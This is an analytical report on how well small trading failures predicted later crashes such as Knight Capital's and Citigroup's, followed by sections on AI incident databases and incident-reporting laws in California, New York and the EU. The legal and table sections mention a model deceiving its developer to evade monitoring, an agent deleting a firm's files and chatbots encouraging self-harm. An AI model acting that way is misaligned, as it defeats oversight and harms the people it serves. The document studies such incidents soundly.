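Most mini flash crashes left little visible damage because prices usually recovered within minutes and exchanges often cancelled the worst trades. After the Progress Energy crash, Nasdaq cancelled about 57 trades, or 53 according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Daily Speculations. The cancellations raised the day's official low from $4.57 to $38.38, so the official figures showed a 14% fall from the opening price instead of a 90% crash.

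Exchanges could exclude a crash from a stock's recorded low for the day even when they let the trades stand. NYSE Euronext did this after American Electric Power and NextEra fell in May 2013, calling the trades "aberrant". Someone looking for past failures in daily price records would have missed both crashes.

Cancelling trades protects people who accidentally sold at absurd prices, but it also makes mistaken orders cheaper for the firms that send them. It can also discourage buying during a crash, when the market needs buyers, because a trader who buys a collapsing stock at $20 may later have the purchase cancelled.

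The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual process by which people come to accept warning signs because nothing terrible has followed them. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seal damage on earlier flights had at first alarmed engineers, but as flights kept returning safely, they and their managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk.

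The UK government's Foresight project applied the idea to computer trading in 2011, warning that people might come to see extremely rapid crashes as normal until a disaster happened. Berman quoted the passage in his speech that September, weeks after its publication. The passage also listed feedback loops among programs as a possible cause of instability, although the project had found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading made markets more volatile.

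Berman replied that these findings seemed a bit contradictory and that a regulator could not tell from them what to do next. Both findings can be true, because fast trading could leave volatility unchanged on nearly all days and still make a rare crash much worse. That effect would hardly show in an average over many days. His complaint about the lack of a practical recommendation was fairer.

He did not respond to the point about normalisation, but earlier in the speech he had remarked that the first circuit-breaker halts were serious news, while later ones barely got a mention. Foresight had warned about this change in attitude. The change does not prove danger, because people also stop paying attention to harmless events. The Challenger engineers were wrong to relax because the damaged seals were part of the mechanism that could destroy a shuttle. Traders were wrong to relax only if mini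 flash crashes had a similar link to a larger failure.

Experiments by the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, published in 2008, show how a lucky outcome can hide a bad decision. Participants, including NASA staff, read about a manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the ending varied:

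- the mission succeeded without trouble;
- a design fault appeared, but luck saved the mission;
- the same fault appeared and the mission failed.

Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the one whose mission had no trouble, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. They treated the near miss as a success, even though it had revealed a fault that could have destroyed the spacecraft. In a related simulation, people who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather.

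A quick recovery from a mini flash crash can lead people to make the same mistake, because it looks like proof that the market can correct itself. The experiments can't show that SEC officials reasoned this way. Berman had looked for causes instead of just pointing to the recoveries, and he called the events disruptive and important.

Berman also worried about investors, and in 2011 he asked who would want to put money into a market full of mini flash crashes. That concern is a reason to be careful with a frightening label, but it doesn't affect whether the label is accurate. An official responsible for public confidence has some incentive to prefer the reassuring account. But Berman also saw the concern as a reason to act, and in 2013 he said there was no excuse for mistakes that did so much harm to confidence.

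Themis Trading's *US Market Structure, the SEC, and Shepard Tones* (2013) criticized Berman's whole approach of examining problems one at a time, arguing that it missed what they added up to. The criticism has some force, since the May crash came from several weaknesses acting together. But a general claim that many flaws add up to a fragile market is hard to test, and Berman's demand for specific causes was a reasonable response to it.

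### The rules regulators adopted anyway

Regulators acted on small events even though Berman rejected the idea that these events were precursors. The main rules dealt with different stages of a sudden price move.

| Rule | Start | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breaker | June 2010 | Pauses a stock after a large move |
| Market access rule | Adopted in 2010 | Makes brokers with direct access to exchanges check orders before sending them |
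| Price bands ("limit up–limit down") | April 2013 | Prevent trades too far from the recent price |

The circuit breaker helped in some early cases. Fortune's *Circuit breakers, yes. But how about the market breakers?* (2010) describes its first halt, in June 2010, after a mistaken trade instantly raised the Washington Post Company's share price from $460 to $919.18. Later that month, it paused trading in Citigroup after a single trade at $3.31, when the stock had been at about $3.80. But the rule took effect only after a trade had already moved the price too far, so it did little for Progress Energy.

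The price bands that replaced it suited such errors better. Shares in large companies cannot normally trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes. With Progress Energy at $44.57, the lower edge would have been about $42.34. The mistyped order could not have traded below that, and the price would have had 15 seconds to recover before a halt.

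Berman cited the bands as an example of a rule that came from understanding what caused small events. The proposal he quoted was meant to address both erroneous trades and "momentary gaps in liquidity". Its drafters therefore considered brief shortages of buyers or sellers a serious problem in single stocks, even though Berman thought that sudden withdrawals had not generally caused the events he had reviewed.

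At first, the bands did not cover the opening and closing minutes of the trading day, which is when Anadarko, American Electric Power and NextEra fell, a few weeks after the rule began. Cui and Gozluklu report that the number of halts later dropped substantially, except on one day in August 2015. Fewer halts do not necessarily mean fewer mini flash crashes, because a 2% move can still happen inside a band.

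In October 2012, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that the measures introduced after the May 2010 flash crash had helped make another one less likely. That is plausible, since the price bands and trading halts limit how far a stock can fall while market makers are absent. But market-wide flash crashes are so rare that two years without one is weak evidence that the measures worked.

The market access rule fit Berman's diagnosis most closely, because it aimed to stop mistaken orders before they reached an exchange. It worked only if brokers set sensible limits. Merrill Lynch allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Some of its other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and the firm cut those to 50,000 after the SEC began to investigate.

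In September 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The exchanges fined it another $3 million (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, 2016). In its announcement, the SEC called the disruptions "mini-flash crashes", the term Berman had considered misleading five years earlier.

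Merrill Lynch had also asked the exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades as clearly erroneous, which made the exchanges doubt that the firm's controls were adequate. Any one request could pass for an ordinary slip, but so many were good evidence that the firm was likely to send more mistaken orders, whether or not they also indicated a risk of another market-wide crash.

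## Did later trading failures resemble the small ones before them?

Smaller failures had already exposed some of the problems behind three later ones: BATS's share sale in March 2012, Knight Capital's runaway orders that August, and Citigroup's mistyped order in May 2022. Only the BATS failure resembled a mini flash crash. For Knight and Citigroup, the best warnings were earlier mistakes in sending and checking orders, at the same firms or similar ones.

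Other markets also moved suddenly in these years, including US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014 and exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015. The three cases here are easier to compare with earlier events because the company or its regulators established what started each one.

| Failure | Trigger | Amplifier | Earlier small failures with a similar cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATS, 23 March 2012 | A software bug in an opening auction | Sweep orders that used up the bids on Nasdaq | Mini flash crashes (amplifier only) |
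| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Old code left on one of eight servers | No automatic limit on the orders sent | Excess trades at the Direct Edge exchanges, and Knight's own error of October 2011 |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | A number typed in the wrong field | Warnings that were easy to dismiss, and no firm limit on the order's total size | Merrill Lynch's mistaken orders, and a warning that a Citigroup trader dismissed in November 2020 |

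### BATS, March 2012

BATS was the third-largest operator of US stock exchanges, with 11% of trading volume, according to CFA Institute's *Three Lessons from the Failed BATS IPO* (2012). It planned to start trading in its own new shares with an auction on one of its two exchanges.

According to BATS's account in Mondo Visione's *BATS BZX Exchange Post-Mortem* (2012), the system that matched orders for stocks with symbols from A to BFZZZ hit a bug related to initial public offering auctions at 10:45 a.m., and the exchange lost access to customers' waiting orders in those stocks. At 11:14, BATS published an opening trade of about 1.2 million of its own shares at $15.25, but normal trading in them never began on its exchange.

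The 1.5-second collapse to $0.0002 that Golub and colleagues describe happened on Nasdaq. Hern (2012), in *The most awkward flash-crash possible*, describes a chart showing 176 trades and a 99.75% fall in less than a second, which implies a low of about four cents. The sources disagree about the lowest price, but both describe a near-total loss in under two seconds.

Sweep orders drove the fall, amplifying it as they had most of the earlier mini flash crashes that Golub and colleagues analysed. Nasdaq's order book was probably almost empty, because the stock had only just opened and its home exchange could not trade it. The evidence for sweep orders is weaker here than for the earlier crashes, because Golub and colleagues mention the BATS case only in their introduction and BATS did not discuss sweep orders in its own account.

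Earlier mini flash crashes gave no warning of the trigger, which was the first listing of a company's shares on the exchange. Joe Ratterman, BATS's chief executive, said staff had tested the system for months. BATS had also scheduled daily practice auctions from 13 March, using a made-up stock with the symbol ZBZX (BATS, 2012). That symbol was outside the range of symbols that failed, so the practice auctions may have run on a different part of the system. The bug also involved only certain orders restricted to regular trading hours, so tests without those orders would not have revealed it.

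The failure spread to one other well-known stock, Apple, where outdated quotes from the faulty exchange led to three mistaken trades that set off the single-stock circuit breaker. Ratterman argued that the trading pause proved the new safeguards worked. It probably did help Apple, but the safeguards did not prevent the collapse in BATS's own shares.

Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *Apple and the risks of trading 29,000 times per second*, reports that investors were already complaining about a similar event three days earlier, when Apple suddenly dropped from just under $600 to $570. The auction bug appeared only on the Friday, so the earlier drop probably had another cause, which weakens the case for calling it a precursor.

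The BATS collapse is also weak evidence that small crashes lead to large ones, because it was a mini flash crash. It affected one stock for about a second, and the exchanges cancelled the trades. It had serious consequences because the shares were BATS's own. BATS abandoned the sale, and Ratterman lost his position as chairman.

The failed auction may have been more useful as a warning to other exchanges. Two months later, system problems disrupted Facebook's first day of trading on Nasdaq, which offered its members up to $62 million for their losses. In *Developing Solutions to Ensure that the Automated Systems of Our Marketplace*, Aguilar (2013), then an SEC commissioner, cited both cases in support of new rules for exchanges' systems.

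### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US stocks. The most detailed account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The failure took nine years to develop:

- In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
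- In 2005, Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
- In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for handling small investors' orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
- On 1 August, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market long after the customers had all the shares they wanted.

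In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

Mini flash crashes gave no warning of Knight's failure. They usually come from an order that trades at a bad price, whereas Knight sent far too many orders at ordinary prices, and the damage to prices built up over minutes. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

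One of Knight's own safeguards had the same weakness. It kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but did not stop a program from sending a reasonably priced order thousands of times. It also did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.

### The 97 emails

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails reporting an error described as "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. The emails concerned a different group of orders, which customers had sent for pre-market trading, but the error had the same cause as the failure after the open.

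Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the failure.

The emails were a stronger warning if such messages were rare on ordinary days, but the SEC did not report how often they arrived. If staff received dozens every morning, 97 more would not have stood out. But an error naming a function that Knight had not used for nine years was probably very rare on ordinary days, so it should have been strong evidence that something was wrong. Staff also had almost an hour and a half to investigate, far longer than anyone has during a mini flash crash.

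Once trading began, nothing stopped the orders automatically. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and heavy trading delayed its figures.

They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

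### Two earlier errors like Knight's

Knight had made a similar but smaller mistake ten months earlier. In October 2011, after a weekend test of its emergency systems, one of its trading desks kept using the test data on Monday morning to produce real quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a list. These repairs were sensible but covered only the system that had failed. The SEC found that Knight had not considered whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

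The two errors had different triggers, the use of test data in one case and a missed server in the other. But in both cases, Knight lacked a check that could stop wrong orders from any system. A review of what let the October loss grow to $7.5 million could have led Knight to add one.

Knight had also reviewed its safeguards in 2011, before the market access rule took effect, and decided that they met the rule. It mostly confirmed that existing safeguards worked and did not consider what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

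Another warning was the case of Direct Edge, a company the SEC publicly sanctioned in October 2011 after its exchanges accidentally traded about 27 million excess shares. The table combines figures from Aguilar and the SEC's order, with rates calculated from them.

| | Direct Edge | Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Just over 4 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Shares traded | 27 million | 397 million |
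| Shares per minute | 6 to 7 million | 9 million |
| Number of stocks | About 1,000 | 154 |
| Average shares per stock | 27,000 | 2.6 million |
| Loss | $2.1 million | More than $460 million |

The two companies traded at fairly similar rates, but Knight's error lasted about ten times as long and involved far fewer stocks. Knight therefore pushed prices against itself, buying shares as they rose and later selling them for less. It traded 15 times as many shares as Direct Edge but lost more than 200 times as much money. Direct Edge's error was a good warning about what faulty software could do, but anyone who judged the danger by its $2.1 million loss would have greatly underestimated it.

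### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, each worth about $7,684. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units and created an order worth $444 billion.

The form normally displayed the order's value as a check. But a data feed was down, so the program used a price of −1 instead of $7,684 and showed the trader a value of −58,000,000. The correct total appeared elsewhere on the screen, but the trader looked only at this figure, which seemed to match the intended order.

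Citigroup's systems stopped most of the order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the figures.

| What happened | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that the trader could not override blocked the order | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected the order because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading began, then automatic checks suspended it | 242 | $163 billion |
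| The order remained active until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader received 711 warnings in a single window, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One click dismissed every warning the trader was allowed to override. A warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list, but because of the missing data it did not include the figure. The trader then confirmed an order shown on the next screen as worth about $196 billion.

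Two teams that were supposed to catch such errors missed this one. An employee covering for colleagues on holiday did not report 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, that employee's team phoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. The other team, whose software had filtered out most of its alerts, emailed about the problem only after the order had been cancelled. The trader found the mistake after noticing an unexpected position, and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it started trading.

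By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall and do not estimate how much of it Citigroup caused. Given their timing and size, the sales were very likely a large part of the cause.

Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined it £33.9 million. Both fines were 30% lower because Citigroup settled.

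The case shows that the kind of human error Berman blamed for sudden moves in single stocks can also disrupt a whole market. This is consistent with his diagnosis, since he also blamed a lack of checks. But it is a reason not to dismiss small events just because they began with a typing mistake.

Automation also limited the damage. The selling program was designed to spread its trades over the rest of the day, so it had sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken order when the trader cancelled it.

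### What Citigroup already knew

The most important missing safeguard was a firm limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its $4 billion threshold would have stopped the whole order. The London desk had only a $2 billion limit per stock, which was too high to be much use. Merrill Lynch's mistaken orders had already exposed the same weakness, and the SEC had described those orders publicly in 2016.

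Citigroup had also relaxed a safeguard that suspended an order if the stock's price moved by 5%. It raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review the change for two years. The FCA found that the original threshold would have reduced the sales.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes three smaller incidents at the firm in the four years before the error:

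- In May 2018, Citigroup bought 2 million shares without making the matching sale. An exchange had rejected both orders for being too large, but staff noticed only one rejection in time. The firm lost $2.7 million.
- In November 2020, a trader dismissed a pop-up warning about price limits. The warning was the result of a faulty software update, but the trader said such pop-ups were common. The loss was minor.
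- In May 2021, Citigroup sent more than a million unwanted orders for one stock to an exchange. A bug had switched off a check for duplicate orders four months earlier, and the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did.

The closest precursor to the 2022 error was an incident in November 2020 involving the same trading desk and order system. In both cases, the trader clicked past a warning. The 2020 incident also showed why a repeat was likely, since people stop reading warnings that are usually unimportant.

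Three months before that incident, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers were not monitoring how often traders overrode warnings, and that mistaken orders could disrupt the market as a result. The firm then had 21 months before the 2022 error, which was enough time to act.

This record makes the error look more predictable than it was. The PRA selected these incidents after the failure, and Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its auditors found. In August 2020, the PRA had also written to other firms about weak trading safeguards across the industry. The warnings were a good reason for Citigroup to improve its safeguards, but no one could have used them to predict which firm would have a serious failure, or when.

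### Which small failures were informative

The most informative small failures were mistakes that got past a safeguard the firm would rely on again. They showed that a different mistake could get past it too, even if the original one never recurred. The size of the loss was a poor measure of a failure's importance, since the November 2020 incident at Citigroup was important but cost almost nothing.

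Mini flash crashes provided limited information about later failures because public trade records do not identify the firm behind an order or the safeguard that should have stopped it. They did show how sweep orders could empty one exchange's order book, as happened at BATS. But outsiders could not see most of the problems at Knight and Citigroup until regulators investigated.

These three cases cannot show how well small order errors predict large ones, because they exclude firms that had similar errors but no serious failure afterwards. Researchers could test this as Yorio and Moore did for accidents at US mines, by checking whether brokers with more order errors in one year had more large losses in the next. They would again need to adjust for size, measured here by each broker's trading volume.

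## What do AI incident records capture, and what do they miss?

Public records of AI incidents mostly capture harm that journalists noticed and traced to an AI system. They miss much of the harm that happens in private. New reporting laws will probably add little to what the public sees, because their thresholds are high and the reports are confidential.

Thresholds and access to data were also why Nanex and the SEC disagreed about mini flash crashes. US stock trades leave a public record, so Nanex could search past trades for small failures, but nobody outside an AI company can search its users' conversations in the same way.

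### How the two main databases collect cases

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit documents, mostly news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. The database held just over 750 incidents in September 2024 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*) and 1,460 by mid-2026 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

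A small group submits most of the incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions up to mid-2026, 84% came from 123 named contributors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that, at an earlier date, seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of all incidents.

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

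1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models also label each article separately. If most articles about an event have a different label, the event takes that label instead.
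4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and merges any that match.

By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its growth rate is unclear because the OECD reports about 10 new entries a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

### What counts as an incident, a near harm or a hazard

The AIID defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The AI system need not be the only cause. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

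"Near harm" is a narrower term than "near miss" usually is. The AI system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system must have stopped it. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator can count an event as a precursor even when the plant's own backup equipment worked.

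The OECD's term "hazard" is broader, covering any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, regardless of what prevented the harm. The robot that shut itself down could therefore be recorded as a hazard if a news outlet covered it.

The AIID normally leaves out errors that stay inside testing, demonstrated security flaws that nobody has exploited, ordinary service outages, and errors that someone catches in time. For example, if a chatbot invents a court case, that counts as an incident if a lawyer files the document containing it, but not if the lawyer notices the error first. The database is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots invent cases.

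### What the databases miss and what they count twice

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and get that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the harms that reached each stage passed it, one in 64 would appear in the database. The real shares are unknown and differ greatly between types of harm. A fatal robotaxi crash will probably pass every stage, but the harm done by a credit-scoring program that penalises people in certain postcodes may never be detected.

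Relying on news reports favours some harms over others. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the media prefer surprising or controversial events. Only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. In the study, one prolific submitter said they stopped adding articles when they found nothing new or ran out of time.

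*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' SEC filings, reports a similar bias towards large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet. This doesn't show that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because they also have a huge number of users and get a lot of press coverage.

Databases can also count the same harm more than once. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. If a family sues an AI company months after a death, the monitor may therefore count the lawsuit as a second incident. AIID editors would normally attach it to the first.

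Mengesha and colleagues saw how much this can matter when they searched both databases for US cases of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |

Matching OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but the separate cases they covered rose only from one to three. Most of the other entries were duplicates or articles about the general problem. Entry counts in the AIID can instead understate harm, because one entry can represent thousands of harms. Two of the 12 entries for 2025 accounted for nearly all of an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances. One was based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and the other on a survey of chatbot characters designed to promote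 harm.

Changes in method and in press interest can affect the numbers too. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and then began relabelling its older entries, so a comparison across that date may partly reflect the switch. Press coverage of a theme can also fade while the harm continues. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage while others declined or came and went.

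### Why a rising count can go with a falling rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose a chatbot has these figures in two consecutive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per billion conversations | 100 | 50 |

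Incidents doubled while use quadrupled, so the rate per conversation halved. A headline that mentioned only the doubling would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had become more dangerous to use. But twice as many people were harmed, so the lower rate would not be a reason for regulators to relax.

This calculation assumes that the same share of harms was recorded in both years. If journalists became twice as likely to report each harm, the true number of harms did not change and the rate fell by three-quarters. If they became half as likely, the true number quadrupled and the rate stayed the same.

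AI companies rarely publish figures on how much their systems are used, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without them. In aviation, by contrast, analysts know how far passengers fly, so they can calculate deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970 according to the AI Incident Database.

The AIID added 362 incidents in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. ChatGPT's weekly users also grew, from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Dividing incidents by users would not give a meaningful rate, because the database also covers self-driving cars, facial recognition and many other systems. But with use growing this fast, we would expect more incidents even if the technology had not become more dangerous.

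Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm in US chatbot conversations where people sought support about suicide or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published percentages with estimates of how many people used chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
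| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The totals are rough. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, including those that play characters and are popular with teenagers. OpenAI had measured harmful responses in "challenging" conversations, so applying the results to all conversations probably exaggerates the harm.

The trend is more reliable than the totals but still uncertain. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, they found a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, and a 10% probability that the rate had risen. In the remaining 32% of cases, the data showed no clear trend.

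### When the law requires a report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, since it doesn't depend on a journalist hearing about an event. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

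- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

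A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

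New York's RAISE Act has the same four-part definition but a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states, developers have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

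The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
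- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act sets separate reporting duties for two groups of companies. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have had to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as programs that assess whether people can repay a loan. As adopted in 2024, it gives them at most 15 days to report, or ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

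The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it will have little practical effect until the new dates because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

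### Which minor events fall below the thresholds

The invented events below show how much the definitions differ. We assume that a news outlet covered the event for the OECD column, and that the Act's reporting duties apply to the system for the EU column.

| Event | AIID | OECD monitor | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Near harm | Hazard | No report | No report |
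| An AI agent deletes a small firm's files | Incident | Incident | No report | Only if the harm to property is serious |
| A hiring program illegally rejects women | Incident | Incident | No report | Report |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Probably not an incident | Probably a hazard | No report | Probably no report |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but does no harm | Probably not an incident | Probably a hazard | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report |

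The EU's threshold for violations of rights is much lower than the American ones, but its law covers only events that cause harm or break the law. California and New York cover one kind of event that causes no harm, in which a model deceives its developer. None of these laws requires companies to report near misses in general, although most of the nuclear regulator's evidence about accidents comes from near misses.

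A market crash caused by an AI system might also fall below the thresholds. The two American laws do not count a loss in share value as property damage, so investors could lose more than $1 billion without meeting that part of the definition. In the EU, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible to qualify, and even the May 2010 crash mostly reversed within half an hour.

### What developers can see in their logs

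OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. The two public databases contained only a handful of individual self-harm cases for the whole year. Most of the conversations OpenAI counted probably did not lead to harm, so the two counts measure different things. But only OpenAI could count the conversations and check how its models had responded.

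Logs can also help explain a failure by showing which model version was running, what the user asked and which safeguards failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse causes or hold developers accountable while such records stay inside the companies. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies would have given regulators the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause, which is far more than a news article usually contains.

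The public will see little of what AI incident reports contain. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and those on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine the EU reports or make them public.

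Companies can choose which other figures to release. OpenAI gave some of its results only as graphs or relative changes, and Google had published no comparable figures for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. Logs are also incomplete, because a company can see a conversation but usually not what the person did afterwards. Families, doctors and courts may know, but this information normally reaches the public databases only if a journalist writes about it.

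## How should a minor AI incident be read?

The harm caused by a minor AI incident is a poor guide to how serious it was. It is more useful to find out which safeguards failed, which ones were left, and where else people rely on them. Experiments from 2026 found that AI agents that work safely alone can behave much worse in groups, so such agents may be less safe than they appear.

### What writers on AI take from the May 2010 crash

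Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, retells the May 2010 crash and draws three lessons:

- Simple programs can interact in ways that nobody expects.
- A sensible instruction can do great damage once the assumption behind it stops being true. The mutual fund's program, for example, treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.
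- Safeguards have to work automatically when events move too fast for people, as the five-second halt in the E-mini did.

Bostrom calls the story of the crash a digression because the trading programs were not very intelligent and posed a fundamentally different threat from superintelligence. The crash illustrates how automated systems can fail, but he does not use it to predict an AI catastrophe.

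In *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. He compares Knight Capital's trading failure to a runaway gun, because it mostly hurt one company, and the May 2010 flash crash to a forest fire, because it spread. He notes that mini flash crashes have become normal and concludes that the conditions for a larger crash remain, so markets still need circuit breakers. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he says that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

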